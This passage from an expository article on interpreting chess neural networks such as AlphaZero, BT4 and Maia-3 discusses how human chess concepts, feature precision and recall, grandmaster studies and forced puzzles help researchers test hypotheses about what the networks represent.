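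Schut and colleagues checked whether each candidate concept was useful by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify it. This check removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether the remaining concepts were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which removed 27.1% of them and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. This is encouraging, but each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and no comparison group studied other positions. Some of the gain could have come from the later puzzles being easier or from the players getting used to AlphaZero's style.

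### How human categories return

Even these methods depend on human ideas when someone has to explain the results. Schut and colleagues linked their new concepts to familiar ones, such as space and king safety. They also went back to a single correct answer, giving grandmasters credit only for choosing AlphaZero's move. Several grandmasters mentioned that move in their comments but played another.

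The researchers checked the features in BT4 in a similar way. They wrote a chess rule for each feature they presented and measured the feature's precision and recall against it. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. A feature for enemy knights scored 100% on both. A feature for mate threats by the enemy queen had 67.0% precision but only 10.0% recall, so it may respond to a narrower kind of threat that has no name in chess.

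A feature's name can also be more specific than its rule. One feature is labelled as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate, but its rule tests only whether the piece can give check. The published table covers 21 features, while the substitutes for BT4's 15 layers contain about 490,000. The researchers say the list is not exhaustive and that some features remain hard to interpret.

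Three players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored features from 1 to 5. The feed-forward features averaged 4.15 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. The features averaged only 2.25 for complexity. The ratings show that people can see a common pattern in many features. But a feature that tracks something unfamiliar to chess players could score badly even if BT4 relies on it.

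Monroe and colleagues found more direct support for human themes. They trained a similar decomposition on Maia-3 without labels, and many of the 8,192 features corresponded to tactics such as forks and pins. These features were most active on the squares involved in the tactic. However, Maia-3 learned by imitating people, so human categories are less surprising there than they would be in a network trained on self-play.

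### What human categories make possible

Themes and forced lines have a great advantage over features found without them because they let researchers make predictions that can fail. In the running example, h4 was known in advance from the recorded line, so finding that other squares mattered as much would have counted against the look-ahead hypothesis. Without such a prediction, a researcher choosing from hundreds of thousands of features can nearly always find a few that seem to explain a move.

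Themes helped in the same way with the Maia-3 head that looked like a fork detector but wasn't one, because the fork theme includes forks by pawns. Nearly all the positions where the head was most active involved knights, so someone who described it from those positions alone might never have tested a pawn fork.

Known answers also make errors easy to recognize. According to Sandmann and colleagues, 45.6% of forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This comparison would be impossible in a quiet position with five reasonable moves, because there is no single correct move. The researchers then used familiar terms such as king safety to describe what might be pulling the network away from the solution,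 and tested the idea by steering the network.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that those terms are imperfect substitutes for whatever the network represents. The terms score the board after a single move, so a sacrifice can look unsafe even when it forces mate two moves later. The network may also use features that match none of the terms.

Features from ordinary games may therefore be most useful for suggesting new kinds of puzzles. The example of the knight that defends h7 is a good candidate. A researcher could collect thousands of positions with one adequate defence, use an engine to record the threatened square, keep the positions where a weak network misses the defence, and make an altered copy of each without the threat. If the mechanism in that example is common, patching the threatened square should lower the odds of the defensive move far more than patching any other square,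 excluding those involved in the move or changed by the edit.
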